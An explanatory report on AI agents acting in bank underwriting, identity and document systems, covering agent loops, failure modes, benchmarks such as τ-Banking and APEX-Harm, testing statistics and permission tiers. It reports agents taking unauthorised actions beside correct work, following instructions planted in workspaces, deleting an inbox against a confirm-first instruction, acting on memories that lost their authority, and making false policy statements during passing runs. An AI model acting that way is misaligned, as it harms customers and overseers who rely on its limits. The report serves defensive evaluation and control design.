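# AI Agents Acting on Underwriting, Identity and Document Systems: Limits, Confirmations and Audit Trails

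## What the agents do and which systems they act on

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions using tools, which are functions in other computer systems. Banks, insurers and other institutions are connecting agents to the systems they use to approve loans, issue policies, verify customers' identities and keep legal documents. An action in one of these systems can move money, change an official record or bind the institution to a contract. Institutions therefore face questions that mostly don't arise with chatbots: how much an agent may do before a person reviews it, what enforces that limit, how to stop or reverse a mistake, and how to work out months later what happened and why.

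### The agent loop

Suppose a small business applies to a bank for a $40,000 loan and the bank hands the application to an agent. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains the bank's instructions, a list of available tools, the application and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads this text and writes a tool call, a structured request to run one function with named arguments, such as `get_credit_report(applicant_id="4471")`.
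3. The harness checks the request against any limits the bank has programmed in, and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt. It may be a credit score, an error message or the text of a scanned page.
5. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again: another tool call, a question for a member of staff, or a message that the task is finished.

The model outputs only text. Every change to the bank's records passes through the harness, so the bank can refuse, delay or log a request there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that runs between one model call and the next. In the paper's account, the harness moves information among the prompt, the full transcript of the run, a memory that lasts from one run to another, and the environment, which here means the bank's own systems. The harness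 also affects how well the model performs. The paper cites tests of coding agents in which harnesses running the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in how much text they processed per solved task, and others in which the ranking of models reversed when the harness changed. A bank's test results therefore apply to the model and harness together, and a change to either is a reason to test again.

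In a fixed workflow, programmers set the order of steps in advance. The software checks identity, then credit, then income, and if a bank statement is missing, it follows the branch written for that case. An agent chooses its next step as it works, so it might ask the applicant for the missing statement, search the document store for it, or continue without it. This helps with applications that fit no standard pattern, but it also means the bank cannot list and test every possible sequence of actions.

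The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes agents as systems that plan and execute complex goals independently. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, says a genuine agent decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Mills complains that vendors now also apply the label to older rules-based workflows.

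Mills also separates autonomy from automation, and two Allianz systems show the difference. In German pet insurance, software extracts the text of an invoice, models compare the key fields with the policy, and uncertain cases go to staff. This process follows a fixed route and needs no agent. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims went through it fully automatically in 2025. The company's agent-based system for spoiled-food claims in Australia has more freedom to choose its steps but less power to pay, because it stops before payment and waits for a person.

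### Underwriting, identity and document systems

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure somebody, and on what terms. The systems involved include the application file, the connection to credit bureaus, the scoring and pricing models, and the loan ledger or policy register that holds the official record. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) distinguishes between predictive models that score and classify borrowers, generative systems that summarise documents and draft memos, and agentic systems that sequence tasks and take permitted actions across platforms. One vendor's product may combine all three. An agent handling the $40,000 loan would probably call an existing scoring model as one of its tools. A bad outcome could then come from the score, the agent's reading of it, or what the agent did next.

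Identity systems help the bank meet its "know your customer" (KYC) duty, the legal requirement to establish who a customer is and how much risk of financial crime they present. They compare identity documents with outside records, screen names against sanctions lists, and place holds. A hold is a small database entry, often a single field, that can freeze an application or an account until somebody lifts it.

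Document systems store statements, contracts, notices and signatures, and many also generate documents from templates and send them. If a borrower disputes the terms, the stored copy is the evidence. An agent that files the wrong version alters that evidence, even though it moves no money.

### Reads, writes and effects

A read fetches information and a write changes a record. An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the model, such as a payment, a sent notice or an altered record. Every write to the bank's systems has an effect, and some reads do too. When a lender pulls a credit report, for example, the credit bureau may record the inquiry where other lenders can see it. A developer who uses tool names to sort them into "safe" reads and "dangerous" writes will wrongly classify the credit pull as safe.

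Loan ledgers and policy registers are transactional systems, in which writes change official records, money or legal obligations. They usually sit on databases that group operations into transactions. A transaction carries four guarantees:

- Atomicity: either all of its writes take effect or none do.
- Consistency: the rules declared in the database, such as "every loan has a borrower", still hold afterwards.
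- Isolation: transactions that run at the same time do not interfere with one another, to a degree that the operator sets.
- Durability: once the database has committed the transaction, a crash will not lose it.

If the machine fails after subtracting $40,000 from the bank's lending account but before adding it to the borrower's account on the same ledger, atomicity means that the database restores both accounts to their balances before the transfer. The software can roll back the transfer until it commits, after which the bank needs a new transaction in the opposite direction to reverse it.

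These guarantees cover only part of an agent's work. They do not extend beyond the database, so a rollback cannot recall an email or a payment to another bank. A single agent run also spans many separate transactions, possibly in several databases and over several days, and a crash halfway can leave a loan marked as approved with no contract sent. The guarantees do not ensure that the agent's decision is correct, so the database will store a well-formed approval for the wrong applicant as durably as a correct one. Shah and Kathrotia point out that rewinding the conversation by removing steps from the prompt undoes neither a file write nor an outbound request.

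### The $40,000 loan, step by step

The loan needs seven steps. The bank can undo some errors. It can only compensate for others, which means taking a later action, such as a refund or a correction notice, to offset an effect it cannot remove. There are a few errors it can neither undo nor compensate for.

| Step | What it touches | If the step was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the uploaded identity document and bank statements | Document system, read only | Nothing to undo; the agent can read them again |
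| Run the identity check | Identity system; writes a result and perhaps a hold | Undo: staff correct the result and lift the hold |
| Pull the credit report | Outside credit bureau; may leave an inquiry on file | Compensate: the lender asks the bureau to delete the inquiry |
| Assess affordability | A calculation, saved in the application file | Undo: recalculate and replace |
| Decide | Loan system; writes an approval with terms, or a refusal | Undo, as long as nobody outside the bank has heard |
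| Send the contract or refusal | Document system; a message to the applicant | Compensate: withdraw or correct it. An accepted contract is final unless the applicant agrees to a change |
| Pay out | Payment system and loan ledger | Final once the money reaches an account elsewhere; the bank can only ask for it back |

A mistake is easiest to correct between making a decision and sending it, when the decision exists only as an entry in the bank's own records. The mistake may have happened much earlier. If the agent misreads a deposit on a bank statement, that does no immediate harm, but the wrong figure feeds into the affordability calculation, the decision and finally the payment.

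The FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank whose small-business underwriting tool extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy. If that measure counts individual figures, almost one in five could be wrong. The tool cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It drafts material for human credit approvers, and the same accuracy would be hard to defend in an agent that also paid out loans.

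### Pilots and live systems

The broadest adoption figures come from CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 352 financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It found that 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% further along. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. The 52% figure does not distinguish agents that sort internal documents from agents that write to a loan ledger. Mills, drawing on the same survey, notes that most deployments remain limited in scope and under human oversight. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about adoption claims in general because the industry has no clear definition of agentic AI and no settled way to measure its return. Named deployments are more informative because one can at least ask at what point the agent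 stops.

In lending, the agents' work mostly ends with a document for a banker to review. Westpac, an Australian bank, has agents in production that read payslips, extract the figures, calculate income and check the results against policy. Another agent classifies the transactions on bank statements. The bank handles over 32,000 payslips a week, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*, and a banker reviews the output before continuing the application. At DBS, Singapore's largest bank, agents perform more than 70 tasks to produce the first draft of a credit memo, which sets out the case for a corporate loan. Relationship and credit risk managers then refine the draft. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the rollout follows a pilot with 150 employees.

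ING's mortgage agent is harder to classify because the bank has described it in two ways. The Dutch bank piloted it in March 2026 and then prepared it for live use, according to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*. ING writes of a pilot that will scale gradually, with an employee making the final decision on every application. But in an interview with The Banking Scene, the bank described its entire back end, from salary slips to risk profiling and the preparation of the mortgage file, as fully agentic. Both descriptions can be true if agents do all the preparation but make no final decisions. Preparing the file would still give the agents a lot of influence over those decisions. About 80% of ING's applications reportedly fall outside its standard criteria, and staff used to search the documents in those cases by hand (NL Times, 2026). An employee who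 now decides from the agent's analysis depends on what the agent found.

Insurers set similar limits, though they don't always describe them in the same words. Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food spoiled in power cuts. A planning agent starts the work, and other agents check the cover, weather records, signs of fraud and amount due. Another agent handles data security, and an audit agent writes a summary for a member of staff. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* states that a person makes every payout decision. On its responsible AI page, the company says more narrowly that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Reviewing rejections protects customers, but it would not by itself stop the agents from paying claims without a person's approval.

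AIG Assist, AIG's generative AI tool, can easily be mistaken for an agent. Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) reports that the tool already supports underwriting at AIG's subsidiary Lexington, where submissions have exceeded 370,000. AIG was still developing its system of several coordinated agents in May 2026, according to Musselwhite's *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (2026).

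There is less evidence from live use for customer verification. Incore Bank in Switzerland has completed a proof of concept in which agents gather and validate customer data, score risk and write up the evidence for compliance staff. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC* gives the companies' figure of up to 99% accuracy in extracting data, a best case from a trial. First Internet Bank of Indiana is closer to the running example. It uses agents from the vendor Bretton AI for compliance reviews of applicants for Small Business Administration loans, a US federal programme. According to the vendor's figures in PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People*, reviews that took eight to ten hours now take less than one. The time saved does not show that the agent may clear an applicant without staff.

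In the related field of fraud detection, the FSB describes a large bank whose agent runs continuously and proposes new detection rules. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. This approval matters more than a check on a single case because one bad rule could block many customers at once.

None of these lenders describes an agent that pays out a loan by itself. The closest examples come largely from vendors. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that a real estate professional can prompt MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant, for a mortgage pre-approval letter that names a buyer and an amount, and receive it instantly. Such a letter usually leaves the lender free to refuse the loan later, but a seller may turn away other buyers because of it.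 hyperexponential (2026), which sells underwriting software to commercial insurers, offers a "straight-through" mode in which agents advance work wherever rules, confidence thresholds and authority limits allow. The mode's availability does not show that any insurer has turned it on.

Deutsche Bank has used AI since the summer of 2026 to cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, but CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* does not report who gives the final approval. In *The AI-native mortgage*, ICE Mortgage Technology commits to keeping AI out of final decisions on approvals, pricing and disclosures during underwriting, and to having people authorise every movement of cash once a loan is running.

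## How tool use becomes unsafe and how to measure it

An agent can mishandle the $40,000 loan even when every tool works as designed, because the model chooses which tool to call, when to call it and what arguments to give it. Some of these errors show up immediately in the bank's records, but others are hard to test for because they leave records that look the same as a well-handled loan's.

### Wrong tool, wrong argument, wrong order

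Suppose a loan application arrives without the latest bank statement. The agent has one tool that returns incomplete applications to the customer and another that refuses applications. If it calls the second, the loan system records a refusal that no underwriter intended, and the document system may send the applicant a refusal letter. A customer's wording can also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

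A call to the right tool with a wrong argument is harder to spot. If the applicant's number is 4471 and the agent writes `get_credit_report(applicant_id="4417")`, the harness runs the request because it is well formed and 4417 belongs to a real customer. The agent then assesses the loan using another person's debts, and the credit bureau may record an inquiry on that person's file. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that looks for such errors in the records of agent runs. Among other things, it checks whether an argument has the right type and falls within the permitted range, and whether its value can be traced to anything earlier in the conversation. Here, 4417 would pass the first check but fail the second.

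Neither check helps when the value is genuine but belongs to something else, such as the account number of the applicant's landlord, copied from a bank statement. In a retail test in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order, both of which were in the records.

An agent can also make correct calls in the wrong order. Suppose it starts an identity check and the identity system replies that the result is pending. The agent then approves the loan and pays the right amount into the right account before the result comes back. If the check fails, the bank has already paid someone it cannot identify. If it passes, the bank's final records differ from those of a correct run only in the order of the timestamps. AgentPex treats rules about order as a separate category, which includes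 verifying identity before making any change to an account. Sending a payout twice after a timeout is a related fault, since each call would be correct alone.

### Unauthorised actions beside correct work

An agent may also complete its task correctly and then take an action nobody authorized. *τ-knowledge*, an analysis by Sierra, a company that builds and tests customer-service agents, reports that many models do this when nobody is attacking them. A model that should order a replacement card orders it correctly, then files a fraud dispute without the customer's permission. On the loan, an agent might pay out the $40,000 properly but also change the customer's registered address because the letterhead on a bank statement shows a new one. A reviewer who looks only at the loan file would miss the address change.

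*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when somebody tries to cause the extra action. The researchers gave 12 models 180 tasks each, built from 15 pieces of work in investment banking, law and management consulting. Each workspace held between 115 and 328 files, along with email, chat and a calendar. In every run, a simulated insider had also planted something, such as instructions hidden in a document. The researchers scored the finished work against criteria written by experts, and checked separately whether the agent had done what the insider wanted.

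The agents took the unauthorised action in 41% of runs on average, while their work averaged 0.76 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 8%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash the highest, 58%. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the best work, scoring 0.877, but took the unauthorised action in a third of its runs, which a bank would not have detected by judging the quality of its credit memos.

Every run contained an attack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and attack only once, so the 41% is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. The differences between kinds of attack are more informative. Instructions and scripts that the insider left in the workspace worked in 17% to 29% of runs, depending on the type. When the user unknowingly asked the agent to run a script that the insider had supplied or replaced, the attack worked in 73% to 84% of runs. A loan officer who tells an agent to use the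 team's usual affordability script is making this kind of request.

The agents were also better at protecting information from outsiders than from colleagues. They often refused to email confidential material outside the organisation, but treated copying it to a shared folder or calendar entry as routine, even where an unauthorised colleague could read it. In the loan example, the equivalent would be saving the applicant's bank statements in a folder open to the whole branch.

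### Rules lost during a long task

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a task runs long, many harnesses have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Suppose a loan officer tells the agent on Monday not to send the applicant anything until the officer has phoned her. By Thursday the agent has read statements, tax returns and a credit report, and the harness has compacted the history. The summary records that the applicant qualifies for a $40,000 loan and that the next step is to send the contract. If the summary omits the officer's instruction, the agent may send the contract before the officer has phoned her.

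In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, said she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox and had to run to her computer. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites her account and tests whether compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, could produce the same behaviour. The researchers asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, they told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction not to act until told.

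The same researchers then built a wider test called ConPACT. They inserted instructions of this kind into long histories of chat, tool use and online research, ran several compaction methods on them, and checked what was left. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. With one small commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the set-up, and some methods kept about 90% when the history was a tenth of the usual length. A bank therefore has to measure retention in its own harness rather than assume it is low or high. Instructions about how to do a task survived least often, which is a problem for lenders because many of their rules are of this kind.

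If the harness adds the bank's standing instructions to every prompt, they are less likely to be lost in compaction than instructions that staff or customers give partway through a session. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of these mid-session instructions, which the harness added after each summary. More than 90% of them then survived, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. That is a large improvement, but it would still be a poor safeguard for payouts. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so an agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

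Shah and Kathrotia point to another option: replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the rest of the history unchanged. In a coding test, this solved as many tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. On the loan, the officer's sentence would stay in the prompt word for word, while a placeholder would replace the text of last year's tax return.

### Claims that gain authority in memory

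Some harnesses also keep notes from one run to the next. Suppose the applicant's accountant emails to say that the business has changed banks and gives the new account number. A model stores the note "The applicant's account number is 20938114." A week later, another run reads the note and pays the loan into that account. The accountant may well have been right, but an accountant's email does not entitle the bank to change where the money goes, and the note doesn't show where the number came from.

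Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse", meaning that the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one, the user stated the claim directly. In the other, it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant. They then tested each of seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used systems.

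Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one avoided it only by storing none of the 350 claims. On average, it occurred in 17.8% of cases. This average looks low partly because the systems stored only 26% of the claims that came from a source without authority. Roughly two thirds of those stored claims had lost their limits.

The researchers gave models such a note directly and asked them to carry out a related task. On average, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to memory to action, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the harness labelled each memory with whose authority was behind it, while success on legitimate tasks was almost unchanged, at 40.0% compared with 39.7% before. That success rate is low because the system often failed to store or use memories, so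 a system that remembered more might also have taken more unauthorised actions without the labels. The tasks came from airline, retail and telecom customer service. No lender's memory system has undergone the same test, but the accountant's email closely fits the pattern.

### Testing the final state of the records

The τ-bench (tau-bench) family tests agents that change records while dealing with a customer. A second language model plays the customer and pursues a goal that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and write a database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state that a correct run would have produced. The agent fails the task if the two differ, for example because it missed an update or filed a fraud dispute that the customer didn't request.

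The original version covered airlines and retail. The second added telecom support, and the third added voice calls and a banking extension. Barres, one of the developers, dates the second to June 2025 and the third to March 2026. Sierra also corrected many of the older tasks in the third version.

The banking extension, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks, such as opening accounts, replacing cards and handling disputes. The policy is spread over 698 documents that the agent has to search, and some of the tools appear only in those documents. An average task needs information from 18.6 documents and nine to ten tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the database ends up in the wrong state if the agent handles the requests in the wrong order. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of how agents improve with feedback, is one of several that use the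 test. It notes that all but one of the tasks are graded by software with fixed rules rather than by a language model.

At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score in March was 25.5%. Sierra and Artificial Analysis run the test separately, so some of the rise may come from differences in setup, but most of it is probably real.

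The tasks behind the score of about 50% cover customer support and include no underwriting, so an agent would not necessarily get half of a bank's loans wrong. A bank could also give its loan agent a short policy and a handful of tools. Leading models already pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt, according to Sierra. But finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave agents those documents in March, the best model passed just under 40% of tasks. Its remaining failures came from applying the policy, which a loan agent also has to do.

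Comparing only the final records misses violations made along the way. If the agent pays out before the identity check returns and the check then passes, the final database is correct and the agent gets full credit. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They re-examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in the airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that had passed contained a violation, such as a broken rule or a false statement to the customer about policy. A language model did most of the judging, and the researchers read 131 of the cases themselves.

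AgentPex also finds violations that do not appear in the final records. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline run with a perfect score in which the agent cancelled the correct two flight bookings but never checked that the cancellations had gone through. A bank would care about that omission, though other violations in the same run were trivial, such as overly polite wording. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules. Checking only the final records would still miss such violations whichever model is tested, so a bank's own tests should also check the order of the tool calls and the messages to the customer.

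The expected answers can be wrong too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a corrected edition of the airline test, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the rejected answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. For τ-Banking, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. A bank could ask two underwriters to do the same for its loan cases, and would probably find some unclear policies.

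### Success on every attempt

An average success rate does not tell a bank whether the agent will handle the same kind of application correctly every time. The τ-bench developers therefore also report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.98^8, or about 85%, so it has roughly a one in seven chance of failing at least once in eight attempts.

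To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in seven runs out of eight, its pass^1 is 87.5%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 35 of them exclude the failed run, so its pass^4 is 50%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

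Pass^k differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can discard the failures, such as writing code and keeping the version that passes its tests, but a bank cannot discard a wrong payout. In Cao and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-5 had a pass@4 of 92% and a pass^4 of 58%.

The gap between pass^1 and pass^k also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 had a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% on τ-Banking. If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been about 2% (0.374^4). The model must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

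Whether an agent's errors are random or predictable matters for deciding which applications to give it. Two agents could each succeed 98% of the time, but one has a 2% chance of error on any application, while the other always fails on the same 2%, such as those from businesses registered abroad, and never on the rest. Their pass^8 scores are 85% and 98%. The second agent is much easier to manage because the bank can send foreign-registered businesses to its staff. The first could fail on any application, so the bank can't tell which ones need review.

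### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the agent makes no serious error in 300 trial applications. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because an agent with a small error rate will often get through 300 cases by luck. If the rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

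(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The limit for 300 trials is about 1%. At that rate, the agent would make about 100 errors in 10,000 actions. If each error sent a $40,000 bank payout to the wrong place, the total would be $4 million.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
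| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Deng and colleagues faced this limit when they tested whether three models would carry out an action after a person had refused it. They saw no violations in 100 cases per model, but still give an upper bound of 3.7% on each model's violation rate. This is slightly above the 3% in the table because they used a more cautious formula. Combining the results would give 300 trials without a violation, but a bank that uses one of the models can count only that model's 100.

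The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the live work. Running 20 applications 15 times each gives much weaker evidence than running 300 different ones, because it can reveal only the errors that those 20 trigger. The limit also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because a fraudster looks for a kind of document that the agent misreads and then sends it many times.

Few banks will run 30,000 realistic trials of a payout agent, so testing alone is unlikely to justify leaving one unsupervised. The bank also needs limits on payouts that hold even when the agent makes a mistake. Testing can justify less supervision when staff can undo the agent's actions. For example, a 1% error rate may be acceptable for an agent that files documents, because somebody can move a misfiled one.

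### Trial runs without write access

Public benchmarks do not contain the bank's own applicants, policies or systems. To test with those, the bank can run the agent on real applications with its writes turned off, often called shadow mode. Staff handle each application as usual while the agent works on the same documents. When the agent calls a tool that would change something, the harness records the call and returns a simulated reply. The bank then compares the agent's calls with what the staff did.

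If the harness sends a simulated reply that an approval has gone through, but the agent then looks up the loan and finds no approval, the agent may try again or raise an alarm, neither of which would happen in live use. Letting the agent write to a copy of the loan database avoids this. The harness should also block credit pulls and supply the credit report that staff have already obtained.

When the agent and the staff disagree, the staff are sometimes wrong, so the count of errors will be fairer if an underwriter reviews the differences without knowing which version came from the agent. The underwriter should check the tool calls as well as the decision, because the agent may reach the right decision using another customer's credit report or take an extra action that nobody wanted.

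Trial runs are slow. A lender that receives 50 applications of this kind a week needs six weeks to reach 300, and even if none fails, the result supports only the 1% limit. Trials made up of short cases can also miss whole types of failure. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing until the harness had compacted the history, so a trial in which every application took only a few minutes would have missed the problem. Some trial cases should run as long as the longest real ones, with staff giving instructions near the beginning.

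Shadow mode cannot show how people respond to the agent. If the agent would have asked the applicant for a missing statement but the staff member did not, nobody learns what the applicant would have sent. Simulated customers, as in τ-bench, provide some of this information. The rest comes only from live use, which is a good reason to start with a small number of low-value cases.

### Retesting after a change

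A bank has to retest an agent when it changes either the model or the harness. Shah and Kathrotia cite coding benchmark results in which changing the harness around one model moved its score by more than the gap between the top thirty entries on the leaderboard. The entries differed in other ways too, so the harness may not have caused the whole difference.

Small changes to a prompt can also matter. Deng and colleagues ran 30 retail tasks five times each and counted how often GPT-6.1-Sol completed an action that the customer had approved. It did so in 142 of 150 runs with the original prompt, in all 150 with a version that restated exactly which action the customer had approved, and in 138 with a version that only made the approval sound more emphatic. With so few tasks, both differences from the original could be chance. The effect also varied by model. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given the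 version that restated the approved action, two more tasks succeeded in all five runs, but three that had previously done so no longer did.

A bank that reran only the cases its new prompt was meant to fix would have seen the two improvements and missed the three new failures. The bank has to rerun the whole set of tests after each change, along with every case that has gone wrong in live use. It also needs to know when the model has changed. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the bank can specify one in its settings and switch to the next only after testing it. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the bank can get some warning by running a small set of test applications every day, though only of large changes.

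## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

A bank can estimate from testing how often its agent makes mistakes. The agent's freedom should also depend on the consequences of those mistakes, which vary by action, so the bank has to set limits for each action.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover every action the agent's tools allow, which is usually more than the bank expects it to take. The $40,000 loan needs seven steps, but a tool that looks up a customer's address may also be able to change it, and an email tool can often send messages to anyone. The agents that filed unrequested fraud disputes in Sierra's tests could do so only because they had a tool for filing disputes.

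Each entry should describe a tool call together with its arguments, because the same call can be minor or serious depending on them. For example, a call to `update_customer` can correct a phone number or change the account that receives a $40,000 payout.

The bank then rates each action on four points:

- Possible loss: the most that a plausible error could cost the bank, the applicant or anyone else.
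- Reversibility: whether staff can undo the action, can only compensate for it, or can do neither.
- Number of people affected: one applicant for a wrong approval, but possibly thousands for a wrong scoring rule.
- Speed of detection: how long an error would probably go unnoticed.

Detection speed matters because staff can reverse many errors only for a while. They can correct a mistaken approval until the applicant hears about it. If the bank usually finds such errors a week later, it should treat them as irreversible.

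Once the bank has rated an action, it allows the action, allows it within a limit, requires confirmation (a person's yes or no to that specific action before it takes effect), or forbids it. It is safer to let the worst rating decide the treatment, and to relax that treatment only for a written reason. Adding the ratings into a single score is a mistake, because three good ratings can hide a terrible one. For example, a payment to the wrong account affects few people and is discovered within days, but the money may be gone by then. Actions with similar ratings form a risk tier, and the bank can set rules for the whole tier.

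For the loan, a cautious first version might look like this:

| Action | Possible loss | Can staff undo it? | People affected | When an error would show | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Low | Nothing to undo | One | Perhaps never | Allow within a limit: this applicant's file |
| Run the identity check | Low | Yes | One | Days | Allow |
| Place a hold | Moderate | Yes | One | When the applicant complains | Allow within a limit: this application, with an alert to staff |
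| Lift a hold or override a failed check | $40,000 | Only before payout | One or two | Weeks or months | Require confirmation |
| Pull the credit report | Low | Partly | One | Perhaps never | Allow within a limit: one report, on this applicant |
| Assess affordability | None directly | Yes | One | At the decision, if somebody checks | Allow |
| Approve or refuse | $40,000, or a lost loan for the applicant | Until the applicant hears | One | Months, or never for a refusal | Require confirmation |
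| Send the contract or refusal | As for the decision | Only by a correction | One | Days | Allow within a limit: the exact document a person confirmed |
| Pay out | $40,000 | No | One or two | Days | Require confirmation |
| Change the payout account | $40,000 | Only before payout | One or two | After payout | Forbid |
| Change scoring rules or the agent's own limits | Very high | Partly | Every applicant | Weeks or months | Forbid |

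The agent may place a hold alone but needs confirmation to lift one, although the two actions might change the same database field. A mistaken hold delays an honest applicant, whereas lifting a hold by mistake can let the bank pay an impostor. Refusing an application also needs confirmation, even though no money leaves the bank, because an applicant who never learns of a mistaken refusal cannot complain about it.

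"Forbid" applies only to the agent, so staff can still change a payout account by another route. Forbidding the change also prevents the agent from both changing the account and paying into it, which would let it send the loan anywhere. These treatments take effect only when the bank's permission system enforces them.

### Human underwriters' limits as a guide

Lenders and insurers have long restricted what their staff may approve alone. A junior lending officer might be allowed to approve loans of up to $50,000 to established businesses with good credit grades, but have to pass larger or weaker applications to a senior colleague or committee. An insurance underwriter's written authority typically specifies the kinds of business they may accept, the maximum sum insured and the permitted departures from standard terms. Many institutions also have one person approve a payment and another release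 it.

The junior officer could approve the $40,000 loan under a limit on each loan, but an agent needs further limits even if it does as well in tests. The officer's limit works partly because the officer is slow. Somebody who approves five loans a day, each for up to $50,000, can commit the bank to at most $250,000 a day. An agent could commit that much in minutes, so it also needs explicit limits on the number of loans and the total amount.

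Managers also can't safely assume, as they tend to with people, that an agent that handles difficult applications well can handle simple ones, because agents' results on tests such as τ-Banking are uneven. The type of application may therefore matter more than the amount. A bank could reasonably let an agent approve a $30,000 renewal but not a $5,000 loan to a company registered abroad.

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version, published on 15 October, replaced that advice with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The change seems right. An underwriter's written authority is a good list of what to limit, but the figures in it depend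 on how people work and fail.

### When confirmation is worth its cost

Confirmation takes staff time and delays the applicant. A simple rule for deciding whether it pays is to confirm an action when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L is the loss the bank cannot recover, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose 1% of payouts would go to the wrong account, reviewers catch 60% of these, and the bank usually recovers half of a misdirected $40,000, which leaves a loss of $20,000. A review takes 15 minutes of an employee's time, at $60 an hour. Then

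0.01 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $120

The review costs $15 per payout and prevents an average of $120 in losses, so it is worth having.

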